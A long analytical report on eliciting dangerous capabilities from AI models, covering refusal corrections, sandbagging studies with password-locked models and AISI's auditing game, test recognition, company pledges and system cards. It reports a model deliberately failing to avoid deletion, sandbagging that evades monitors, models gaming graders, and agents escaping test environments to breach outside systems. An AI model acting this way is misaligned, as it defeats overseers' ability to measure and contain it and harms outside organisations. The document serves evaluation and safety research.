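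A plateau shows only that one kind of effort has stopped helping. On ARC Prize's standard scaffold, each step up in Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum added less than the one before: 21 points, then 16, then about 4, then about 3. Astra reached 99.9% with the other scaffold, but a tester who had seen only the standard scaffold's results could reasonably have concluded that the model's limit was somewhere in the sixties.

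Testers have a much stronger case for judging a model safe if several unrelated methods have all stopped helping and the score is still far below the threshold. OpenAI's hacking tests on gpt-oss came fairly close to this. Several kinds of training and sampling brought little or no gain, and the model scored zero on the simulated networks, although the scaffold remained a weak point. The newest models are harder to judge, because all ten that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Their scores are therefore lower bounds on what they can do.

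## Models that underperform on purpose or recognise a test

Larger budgets, better scaffolds and repeated attempts raise a score only if the model uses them to do the task. A company could spend months on elicitation in good faith and still record a low score because the model held back. *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the think tank IAPS, describes a case in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

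### Four explanations for a low score

Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 virology questions correctly. It may not know the other answers, it may have refused to give them, or it may have given wrong ones on purpose. It may also have recognised that it was taking a test, which may or may not have changed its answers. How each explanation affects the inability argument depends on whether it weakens the premise about the tasks (1), the attacker's likely score (2) or the margin below the threshold (3).

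| Explanation | Effect on the inability argument | How testers might tell |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model tries and fails | None, since the conclusion is true | Scores stay low under several unrelated methods, including training |
| Refusal: the model openly declines | Damages premise 2, by an amount testers can limit | Count the refusals, or test a reduced-refusal model |
| Sandbagging: the model does badly on purpose | Damages premise 2 by an unknown amount, so nobody can choose a margin for premise 3 | Train the model on correct answers and see whether the score jumps |
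| Test recognition: the model works out that it is in a test | Damages premise 1 if the model then behaves differently from how it would in real use | Compare runs with and without signs of recognition |

Refusals are the easiest of these problems to handle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reports a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct, the score rose by 16 questions to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure in its assessment.

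Testers can't make the same correction for sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer, unlike a refusal, looks like an ordinary mistake. If they counted every wrong answer that might be deliberate as correct, every model would score 100%.

Testing a version of a model that refuses less helps evaluators tell whether the model can't do a task or is only refusing to. On a test of predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of other mammals, the released version of Astra scored 0.42 and the reduced-refusal version scored 0.45, both below the threshold of 0.75. Refusals therefore explain little of the low score. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a similar comparison for Claude Opus 5. The fully trained model refused to run influence operations, and the version that would comply was still far from able to run one on its own. Neither comparison rules out sandbagging, because a model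 can comply with a request and deliberately do the task badly.

### Hiding a capability behind a password

Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, is hard to study in ordinary models because researchers don't know how well the model could have done. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models whose hidden ability they could measure. They trained each model to give strong answers when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong performance without using the password, and compared the result with the model's performance with the password.

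Fine-tuning on correct solutions worked well. On tasks with long answers, such as coding or maths, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on solutions from a mediocre model, it outperformed the mediocre model but often stayed far below its own hidden level, however many solutions they added. They point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which elicited dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Such training may not reveal the full abilities of a new model that is much better than the one that produced the demonstrations.

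Testers who have no demonstrations can use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a good answer. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems in each round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. A model that gets 10% right would produce about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. One that gets 0.1% right would usually produce one or none, so it would train almost entirely on wrong answers. The method recovered most of the hidden performance on coding, but it worked less well on maths, where the locked model imitated a model that solved almost nothing.

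Fine-tuning is least reliable for the dangerous capabilities that would worry a company most. Testers can fine-tune a model on correct solutions to old hacking exercises, but nobody has a worked example of an attack that no human could devise.

### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked, but real testers don't know which models are sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) recreated that uncertainty in a game between two teams at the AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each model that was sandbagging and at 50% or less for each model that wasn't. It had 160 person-hours for the first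 phase, when it could not train the models, and 80 for the second, when it could.

| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's estimate, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks by imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
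| Yew | Innocent: a small model padded to look like a large one | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two models underperforming on purpose. The team's estimates probably overstate its confidence, since the rules rewarded extreme numbers, but its ranking was still poor.

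Reading transcripts misled the team. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they were the kind a weaker model really makes, while the innocent models' odd habits looked like evidence of guilt. Prompting didn't help either, because some prompts, including ones unrelated to the task, raised the innocent models' scores more than Cedar's. The team also used probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

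Training on one correct demonstration of the task worked much better. It raised Cedar above its password-unlocked score on every test where the team tried it, which is how the team caught Cedar in the second phase. The team ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercises, but when the researchers did so after the game, it raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

That gain was larger than the sandbagging, since the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points. One demonstration also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, although Baobab had nothing to hide. A jump after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. A company can make a safety determination without that proof, because what it needs is a score close to what an attacker could get. The training provides this whether the earlier score was low because of sandbagging or poor prompting.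 Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training in the short term to remove any sandbagging, without waiting for a reliable way to detect it.

The demonstration can also give away the answer. Most of the models' scores at noughts and crosses rose to nearly 100% after they saw one game, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. METR's 2024 rule against training on solutions to the test tasks is meant to prevent this.

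### What training on other tasks can do

Many companies would rather not train a model on weapons questions. They could instead train it on harmless tasks and hope that any sandbagging also stops on other tasks. This worked for Cedar, which held back broadly. A demonstration from a science test raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. Demonstrations from other tasks had almost no effect on Oak, which held back only on hacking.

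Greenblatt and colleagues' results seemed more hopeful, because training on one subject usually unlocked hidden ability in the others, even when each subject had its own password. But their models were hiding ability in the training subject too. Training on a subject where the model had never learned to hide its ability was not very effective, which fits the result for Oak. A model that underperformed only on bioweapons questions could probably still do so after a great deal of training on harmless subjects.

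Evidence conflicts on whether training a model to stop refusing also stops it from sandbagging. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation techniques on password-locked models. Taylor and colleagues cite it as further evidence that a few demonstrations can recover a hidden capability, and as a case where anti-refusal training did so too. In Taylor and colleagues' own game, anti-refusal training raised no model's score and lowered most. They note that earlier researchers often used training material much closer to the test. If that explains the difference, anti-refusal training protects against sandbagging only when the developer trains the model to comply on tasks like those in the test.

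### Looking for sandbagging in the answers

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) examines a method from clinical psychology.

 

Someone who knows nothing should guess some answers correctly on a multiple-choice test, so a score far below chance suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser would average 25 correct answers and get 12 or fewer about once in a thousand tests.

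When researchers told the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. Testers could look for such a pattern, but a more capable model could avoid it by copying a weaker model's answers, as Cedar did.

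A model can also score below chance without underperforming on purpose. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and it scored 0%. Picking one candidate at random would succeed 20% of the time. But OpenAI hadn't told the model that exactly one candidate was correct, so Astra may have failed by choosing several or none.

Other researchers look inside the model. Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the weights after their game, hoping to disrupt whatever made the models underperform. The best noisy version of a sandbagging model scored about 9% higher than normal on average, but the gain was still about 4% for models that weren't sandbagging. That difference is too small to show whether a particular model is sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*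 (2026) cites evidence that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) offers an account of how sandbagging works inside test models. Auditors could use it to recover hidden capabilities, but the paper warns that a malicious developer could also use it to train sandbagging that resists this.

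### How far the test models resemble real ones

A real model might hide a capability for more complicated reasons than the simple rule that researchers train into a password-locked model, and its behaviour might depend on the situation in ways that a single demonstration wouldn't change. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill easier to recover. In a small experiment with models that had learned to hide a skill from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as much data, though still little.

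Real sandbagging could be easier to catch in one respect, because a model without a built-in rule might have to reason about when to underperform and by how much, and testers could read that reasoning. This advantage may be shrinking as models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra could do this with maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems before.

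Taylor and colleagues also describe two ways a real model could resist elicitation. It could perform well whenever it seemed to be in training and go back to underperforming afterwards, or it could fail so consistently that reinforcement learning found no good answers to reward. Their experiment can't show how likely either is, because it covered ten models, including those in a practice game, and both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same base model. The success of single demonstrations is a good reason for testers to try them, but weak evidence that a model which doesn't improve has no hidden capabilities.

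AISI also searched its past test runs for overt signs of sandbagging. According to *White Box Control at UK AISI*, it found none, though it did find some cases of models recognising tests and some "soft refusals". This makes obvious sandbagging in those runs unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against the kind Cedar showed, which left nothing suspicious in the transcripts.

### Recognising a test

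*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Developers often measure only the mentions, because they can read them in the model's written reasoning. This can mislead them, since mentions can fall while recognition rises. IAPS reports AISI's results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said it was aware of a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

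The ability to recognise a test may also be hard to train away. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for it in six models with public weights. In one family, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the ability was present before the model had learned to follow instructions, grew during the next stage, and then stayed about the same.

Recognising a test matters less when the test measures capability than when it measures how a model tends to behave. A chemistry problem is just as hard whether or not the model recognises the test. The score suffers only if recognition leads the model to refuse more or underperform on purpose. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites studies that link models saying they are being tested to more refusals and higher safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal sense of being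 tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. Using a version of the model that refuses less should limit the effect of refusals on a capability score.

Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked computer systems outside the scope of its task, and it often considered whether the environment was fake. AISI could not tell how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is fake, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world.

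### What the 2026 system cards conclude

The cards present test recognition mainly as a reason to doubt good behaviour. Apollo Research spent three days testing Astra for deception and sabotage. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

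OpenAI tried to correct for models recognising its tests. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue more than 54,000 coding tasks from its employees' past work, and Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol. Astra also showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. This suggests that those cases don't explain the improvement, but the correction can't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it. On 9 September, OpenAI added to the card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

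Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.8 said it recognised a test more often than other recent models did, but kept its overall rating of alignment risk at "very low", thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8*. His *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that, for that model, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. He objects that this relies on the model revealing its intentions in its visible reasoning. The auditing game supports his objection, since both human and automated readers missed Cedar.

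OpenAI tested sandbagging more directly by telling Astra to underperform. Astra's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to hide the sandbagging, the company's monitors missed most of it. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) points out that these findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade its monitors. They show that Astra can sandbag undetected, but not that it does so unprompted. They also don't undermine Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, because a model can't fake a success. They matter more for its lower ratings, below "High" for AI self-improvement and below "Critical" for biology, because OpenAI can't fully support those by saying that it would have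 noticed any sandbagging.

The safety case for Astra has to rely partly on evidence that the model isn't inclined to underperform on purpose. This makes it a different kind of argument from an inability argument, which is supposed to hold whatever the model's intentions are. Its conclusion also depends on behavioural tests, and a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested undermines those more than any other kind of test.

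### What the pledges say about it

Stelling and colleagues list sandbagging among the ways advanced AI could undermine risk management. The EU Code directly addresses sandbagging in its clause on minimising deception during testing. Fine-tuning has the best experimental support of the techniques the Code gives as examples.

Of the seven companies with elicitation pledges, OpenAI has the clearest rule, the "conservative upper bound" in version 2 of its framework (April 2025). METR quotes no equivalent in the elicitation clauses of the other six. Anthropic's (version 2.2) and G42's clauses deal only with the effects of a developer's own safety training, while Amazon's promise is broad enough to cover sandbagging in principle.

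OpenAI's rule is sensible but hard to apply. A company could take the model's score after training on correct demonstrations and add a safety margin. If nobody can supply good demonstrations, as with designing a new pathogen, the company has little basis for setting an upper limit on the model's ability below 100%. A cautious company would then treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards.

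## How companies have carried out their pledges

### Anthropic's review of its first year

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic listed four ways it had not met the full letter of its rules, two of which concerned elicitation. Some of its tests had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". Its latest round of tests had also finished three days late, which gave the teams time to refine their elicitation.

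Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a question about diluting a sample in several steps, the model would work through each step before giving the final concentration. In best-of-N sampling, the model answers the same question N times, and a program, a second model or a person picks the best answer. Both techniques were well known by 2024, and a customer with an ordinary account could use either.

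Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. According to its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, standard techniques might have produced "slightly better" performance, but the models were still sufficiently far from the thresholds. This is reasonable if the missing gain was small, but Anthropic gave no figure for it. Its safety buffer at the time was sixfold. Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step reasoning alone produced a gain of more than ninefold on many benchmarks, which would have exceeded the buffer, though their estimate came from older models and probably didn't apply in full.

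Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It did not say whether the tests that lacked basic techniques were in the same domain.

The three-day delay is easier to defend, because missing the deadline led to better tests. Anthropic responded by doubling the interval between tests to six months. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the new version, objects that Anthropic promised only to assess its models "routinely" and argues that it should commit to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The objection is fair, since a firm six-month deadline would also have given the teams more time.

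Anthropic recorded the techniques missing from some of its tests in an internal Capability Report. The public learned of the gap only because the company published its review, since outsiders could not have found it from the scores alone. The review didn't name the affected tests, so outsiders couldn't repeat them with the missing techniques to check whether the risk was low. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, because a company that hid the same gap would have looked more careful.

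Anthropic said in the review that it had begun tracking such gaps systematically. In March 2026, it also posted an updated policy on reporting noncompliance, which added channels for reports and let employees ask informally about possible violations. These changes could help the company find gaps sooner. But version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer requires particular elicitation methods, so an employee who saw a badly prompted test might struggle to identify which rule had been broken.

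### Anthropic's later models

Anthropic has continued at least one practice that its policy no longer requires. In February 2026, while version 2.2 of the policy was still in force, it tested the version of Claude Opus 4.6 it planned to release and several versions from different points in training, some with harmlessness training and some without. In September, seven months after the rewrite, it again used a reduced-refusal model, this time to test how well Claude Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the reduced-refusal version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1.

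Anthropic's biological assessment of Opus 5.5 relies heavily on comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with existing chemical and biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1, but not with novel ones, which it calls CB-2. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Comparison saves work and is sensible when two models are similar, but if the testers missed a way around those weaknesses in Mythos 5.1, the same mistake would affect the judgement of both models.

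thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, questions a similar argument about that model, which Anthropic released in July 2026 with less restrictive biological safeguards than those on its Fable models. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks, so that it over-engineered its solutions. thezvi argues that the relevant question is what a smart user could get from the model. A user might be able to correct both habits by telling the model to check its work once and keep to the simplest plan. METR's 2024 guidelines would have testers try such a fix on practice tasks before treating the failures as limits of the model. Anthropic may have done so, but a description of the weaknesses alone doesn't show it.

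Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and thezvi reports that the model could not chain many exploits together as Mythos 5 could. Someone who stole the weights could supply some of the missing training by fine-tuning the model. OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss suggest that fine-tuning may add little, but gpt-oss was a much weaker model, and a stronger one might learn more from the same examples. Testing Opus 5 after fine-tuning it on hacking tasks would provide the best evidence.

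Better elicitation may no longer help much in judging whether a model can automate AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for this ability, but it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day. By July, thezvi was complaining that models had fully saturated the autonomy tests and that Anthropic was going on "vibes". A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. Anthropic would need harder tasks to fix that, because better prompting can't.

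Anthropic's case for Opus 5.5 therefore relies on other evidence. The company judges that the model is far from able to replace its research staff, and its internal measures don't show that AI has doubled the pace of development for a sustained period. It also says that external testing produced consistent findings. METR (2026), which did some of that testing, says its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

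### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

In April 2025, OpenAI pledged to test for dangerous capabilities with a version of the model that has a negligible rate of safety refusals. According to the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model often refused on some of the biology tests, and OpenAI corrected for this in two ways. On the tests for its "High" threshold, the first four in the table, it counted refusals as correct answers. On the tests for its "Critical" threshold, it also ran a reduced-refusal model.

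| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge for creating a biological threat | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Effects of mutations in a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
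| Entry of bat coronaviruses into mammal cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

Astra refused or avoided 27% of the questions on the third test, which is not negligible. OpenAI did not follow the wording of its pledge on that test, but its correction to the score serves the same purpose. OpenAI finds refusals by probing the model's internal activity, so the corrected score could still be too low if the probes missed some.

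SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, corrects for refusals differently. It leaves out the questions that the model refused and calculates the share of the rest that it got right. If s is the share of all questions answered correctly and r the share refused, OpenAI's corrected score is s + r, while SecureBio's is:

s / (1 − r)

On the third test, SecureBio's method would give Astra 38 right out of the 44 questions it answered, or 86%, compared with OpenAI's 90%. The method assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. That may be a good estimate, but the questions a model refuses are probably not typical, so OpenAI's figure is better as an upper limit.

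The reduced-refusal model did worse than the ordinary one on the human protein (0.35 against 0.40). Training a model to comply can evidently make it less capable, as Taylor and colleagues also found, so a company that tested only the reduced-refusal version could underestimate the released one. OpenAI reports the better of the two results, as METR's 2024 guidelines advise.

Astra came closer to the threshold on another test, in which it had to predict how well altered viral shells would package. Given 5,000 labelled examples, web search and a computer for running Python, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.529. OpenAI calls its thresholds for the Critical biology tests preliminary and says that those for the three newest tests were difficult to set. It relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

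Astra's tools and limits varied considerably between tests:

| Test | Tools and scaffold | Attempts and limits |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: exploiting known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | Source code, the patch that fixed each flaw, debugging tools | Five attempts at each flaw |
| ExploitGym: turning known flaws into working attacks | No internet access and no installing of packages during a run | A cap on tokens, but no time limit |
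| SRE-Bench: working out how software functions without its source code | The compiled programs and supporting files | Results for one attempt and for four |
| Supervised attacks on a real browser and operating system | The standard scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, with web access and up to 64 subagents | 41 hours for the browser, under 12 for the operating system |
| PostTrainBench Lite: improving a small AI model | One graphics processor, internet access and stored datasets | Five hours, half the limit in the full version |
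| MLE-Bench Revised: machine-learning competitions | Computing resources and competition data | Up to three scored submissions |

OpenAI put the most effort into the supervised attacks. Astra ran at a reasoning setting called Ultra, and experts watched it for safety but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, it had broken into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. The first result alone could have been dismissed because the target was easier to attack.

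The security company Irregular got a lower result with different tests. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A company with only Irregular's results might have placed Astra below that threshold. The targets were probably different, so the lower result may not be due to elicitation, but Irregular's testing environment also had no access to the public internet.

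OpenAI says it tried various elicitation methods on Astra, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It mentions fine-tuning only as something that might reveal more, along with longer runs, new kinds of interaction and other scaffolds. This is consistent with its pledge, which calls for fine-tuning when attackers are likely to have that kind of access. OpenAI repeats the pledge's warning that its results are a lower bound, but it doesn't estimate how much higher the true figures might be, so readers would have to guess how large a safety margin to add to the 0.528.

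These limits matter most for OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below High for AI self-improvement, which it tested with less generous setups. On PostTrainBench Lite, it halved the time limit. On MLE-Bench Revised, it produced a set of strong solutions using a special scaffold with extra test-time compute, then scored the models by how the solutions they made without that scaffold ranked against the set. OpenAI evidently had a way to get stronger solutions than the ones it scored, although its pledge calls for the best available scaffolds. This choice may be justified if the special scaffold selected solutions by their results on the hidden test data, which a researcher would not have. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing scores with and without the scaffold.

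In another of the self-improvement tests, the model has to find 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of them. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High, but its written description of the test doesn't give the threshold. If a better scaffold helped Astra find two or three more bugs, its score would rise by about 5 to 7 percentage points, which may or may not be enough to reach the threshold.

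OpenAI also discloses several faults in its tests, some of which made models look more capable than they were. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. In a protein test that OpenAI is retiring, the software environment contained the phrase "single_true", from which some earlier versions of the model inferred that only one answer was correct. OpenAI also misconfigured HealthBench, which is not one of the danger tests, and corrected Astra's scores on 22 September. It found that error nearly three weeks after publication, and a similar one in a biology test could have affected a safety determination.

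### Criticism of the companies' testing

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Its main complaint was that the companies rarely explained why their results, which often looked strong, were evidence of safety. It also argued that the companies were failing to draw out their models' full capabilities, and that outsiders could not tell how far short they fell. In the Astra card, OpenAI partly answers the main complaint by giving a threshold for each biology test and explaining how it chose that threshold, but it does much less to address the complaint about drawing out full capabilities.

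Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that OpenAI had mostly not kept its December 2023 promise to test models fine-tuned for the misuse being tested. OpenAI's narrower promise of April 2025 requires this work only when the company plans to release a model's weights, and the company did it thoroughly for gpt-oss. Its record is much better under the newer promise, partly because that promise requires less.

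Critics have also asked whether OpenAI tests its most powerful settings. Its pledge refers to the "highest-capability tier of system settings", but in August 2025 it did not rerun its safety evaluations on the Pro version of GPT-5, which uses extra computation to reason along several lines in parallel. OpenAI said it considered the ordinary version's results strong proxies for Pro's. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi complains that OpenAI again mostly did not test the Pro version of a later model separately, and that it published too little about the tests it did run.

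OpenAI's explanation would be convincing if extra computation barely changed the scores, which McFadyen and colleagues found was true for medical advice but not for hacking. Running a few of the most demanding tests on the Pro version would show whether extra computation mattered here, and would take far fewer resources than repeating all of them.

Google DeepMind promises to "seek to equip" its models with appropriate scaffolding. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi writes that Google's 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro named tests without giving the results. Without the results, readers can't tell how close the model came to a threshold, so they can't tell how much a better scaffold would have mattered.

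### When cybersecurity tests reach real systems

To elicit a model's hacking skills thoroughly, testers remove its refusals, give it good tools and let it work for a long time. This makes the model a capable attacker, and the company has a duty to keep it away from other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems during cybersecurity tests run with reduced refusals. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as the Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

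METR (2026) had seen a related problem in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR could not give a simple capability score because the result depended heavily on how it counted these attempts. Such behaviour also makes containment harder, since a model that looks for weaknesses in the marking software may find one in the system that contains it. METR cautions that the wording of a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

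After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced strict controls on training and evaluations, and it tightened them when it realised that Astra might reach the Critical level. It encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted access to them. It also began monitoring every run in which an Astra model uses tools, with alerts to staff who can stop the run. A new Astra model has to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI employees can use it widely for coding. OpenAI paused any work that didn't meet the new rules until the work complied.

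In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August 2026, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in the spring to "low" after the disclosures about its cybersecurity tests. By the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). These additions test how a model behaves under pressure, but they don't replace the cyber evaluations that the company halted.

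OpenAI still found Astra dangerous under the new controls, but containment limits some tests. OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing software during a run, partly to make escape harder. A real attacker could download whatever they needed. OpenAI doesn't report how Astra would have scored without these restrictions, so people outside the company can't tell how much the restrictions reduced its measured capability.

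Testers can recover some of what they lose when a model works offline. OpenAI stored datasets in advance for PostTrainBench Lite, and a hacking test could likewise include copies of common software packages and manuals. In the supervised attacks, Astra had web access while experts watched. That is closer to an attacker's situation, but it takes many hours of skilled staff time, so a company can do it for only a few targets. The company could use offline tests, which take less staff time, to compare models and save the supervised ones for a model that comes near a threshold.

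A company may have to stop testing altogether. After an agent got past network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Such a pause protects outsiders, but it also stops the tests that would show how capable the models are, so the company has no score to compare with its threshold. When tests are too dangerous to run, it would be sensible to apply Anthropic's old rule, under which a model counted as over the threshold unless the company could show otherwise.

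## What outsiders can verify

Most of what the public knows about how companies have carried out their elicitation pledges comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported its own missing techniques in 2024, and OpenAI decided which settings to describe in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. An outsider can verify a pledge independently only if four conditions hold:

1. The promise is specific, so that some identifiable conduct would break it.
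2. The company discloses what its testers did.
3. An outsider can repeat the tests on the same model and try to get a higher score.
4. The outsider may publish the result, even if it embarrasses the company.

OpenAI's April 2025 promise to test with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" is fairly specific, although OpenAI doesn't say what rate counts as negligible. The Astra card discloses enough to show that the model refused or avoided 27% of the questions on one biology test. An outsider would need the questions and the exact version of the model to repeat that count. Someone who got both under a confidentiality agreement might need OpenAI's permission to report a different figure. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks they graded includes a promise not to interfere with outside findings.

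### One better score against many failed attempts

Suppose a company reports that a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and an outside team then gets 60% from the same model on the same tasks. Unless the model cheated or had seen the answers, the company failed to draw out its full capabilities. The company in effect claimed that no realistic method would score much above 20%, and one counterexample is enough to refute that. OpenAI produced such a counterexample when it nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 with two settings.

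If an outside team gets a higher score than the company did, the company can no longer use its own score as evidence of what the model can't do. The higher score doesn't prove that the company broke its pledge, because the outside team may have used a technique published after the company's tests, or far more computation than the reference attacker has.

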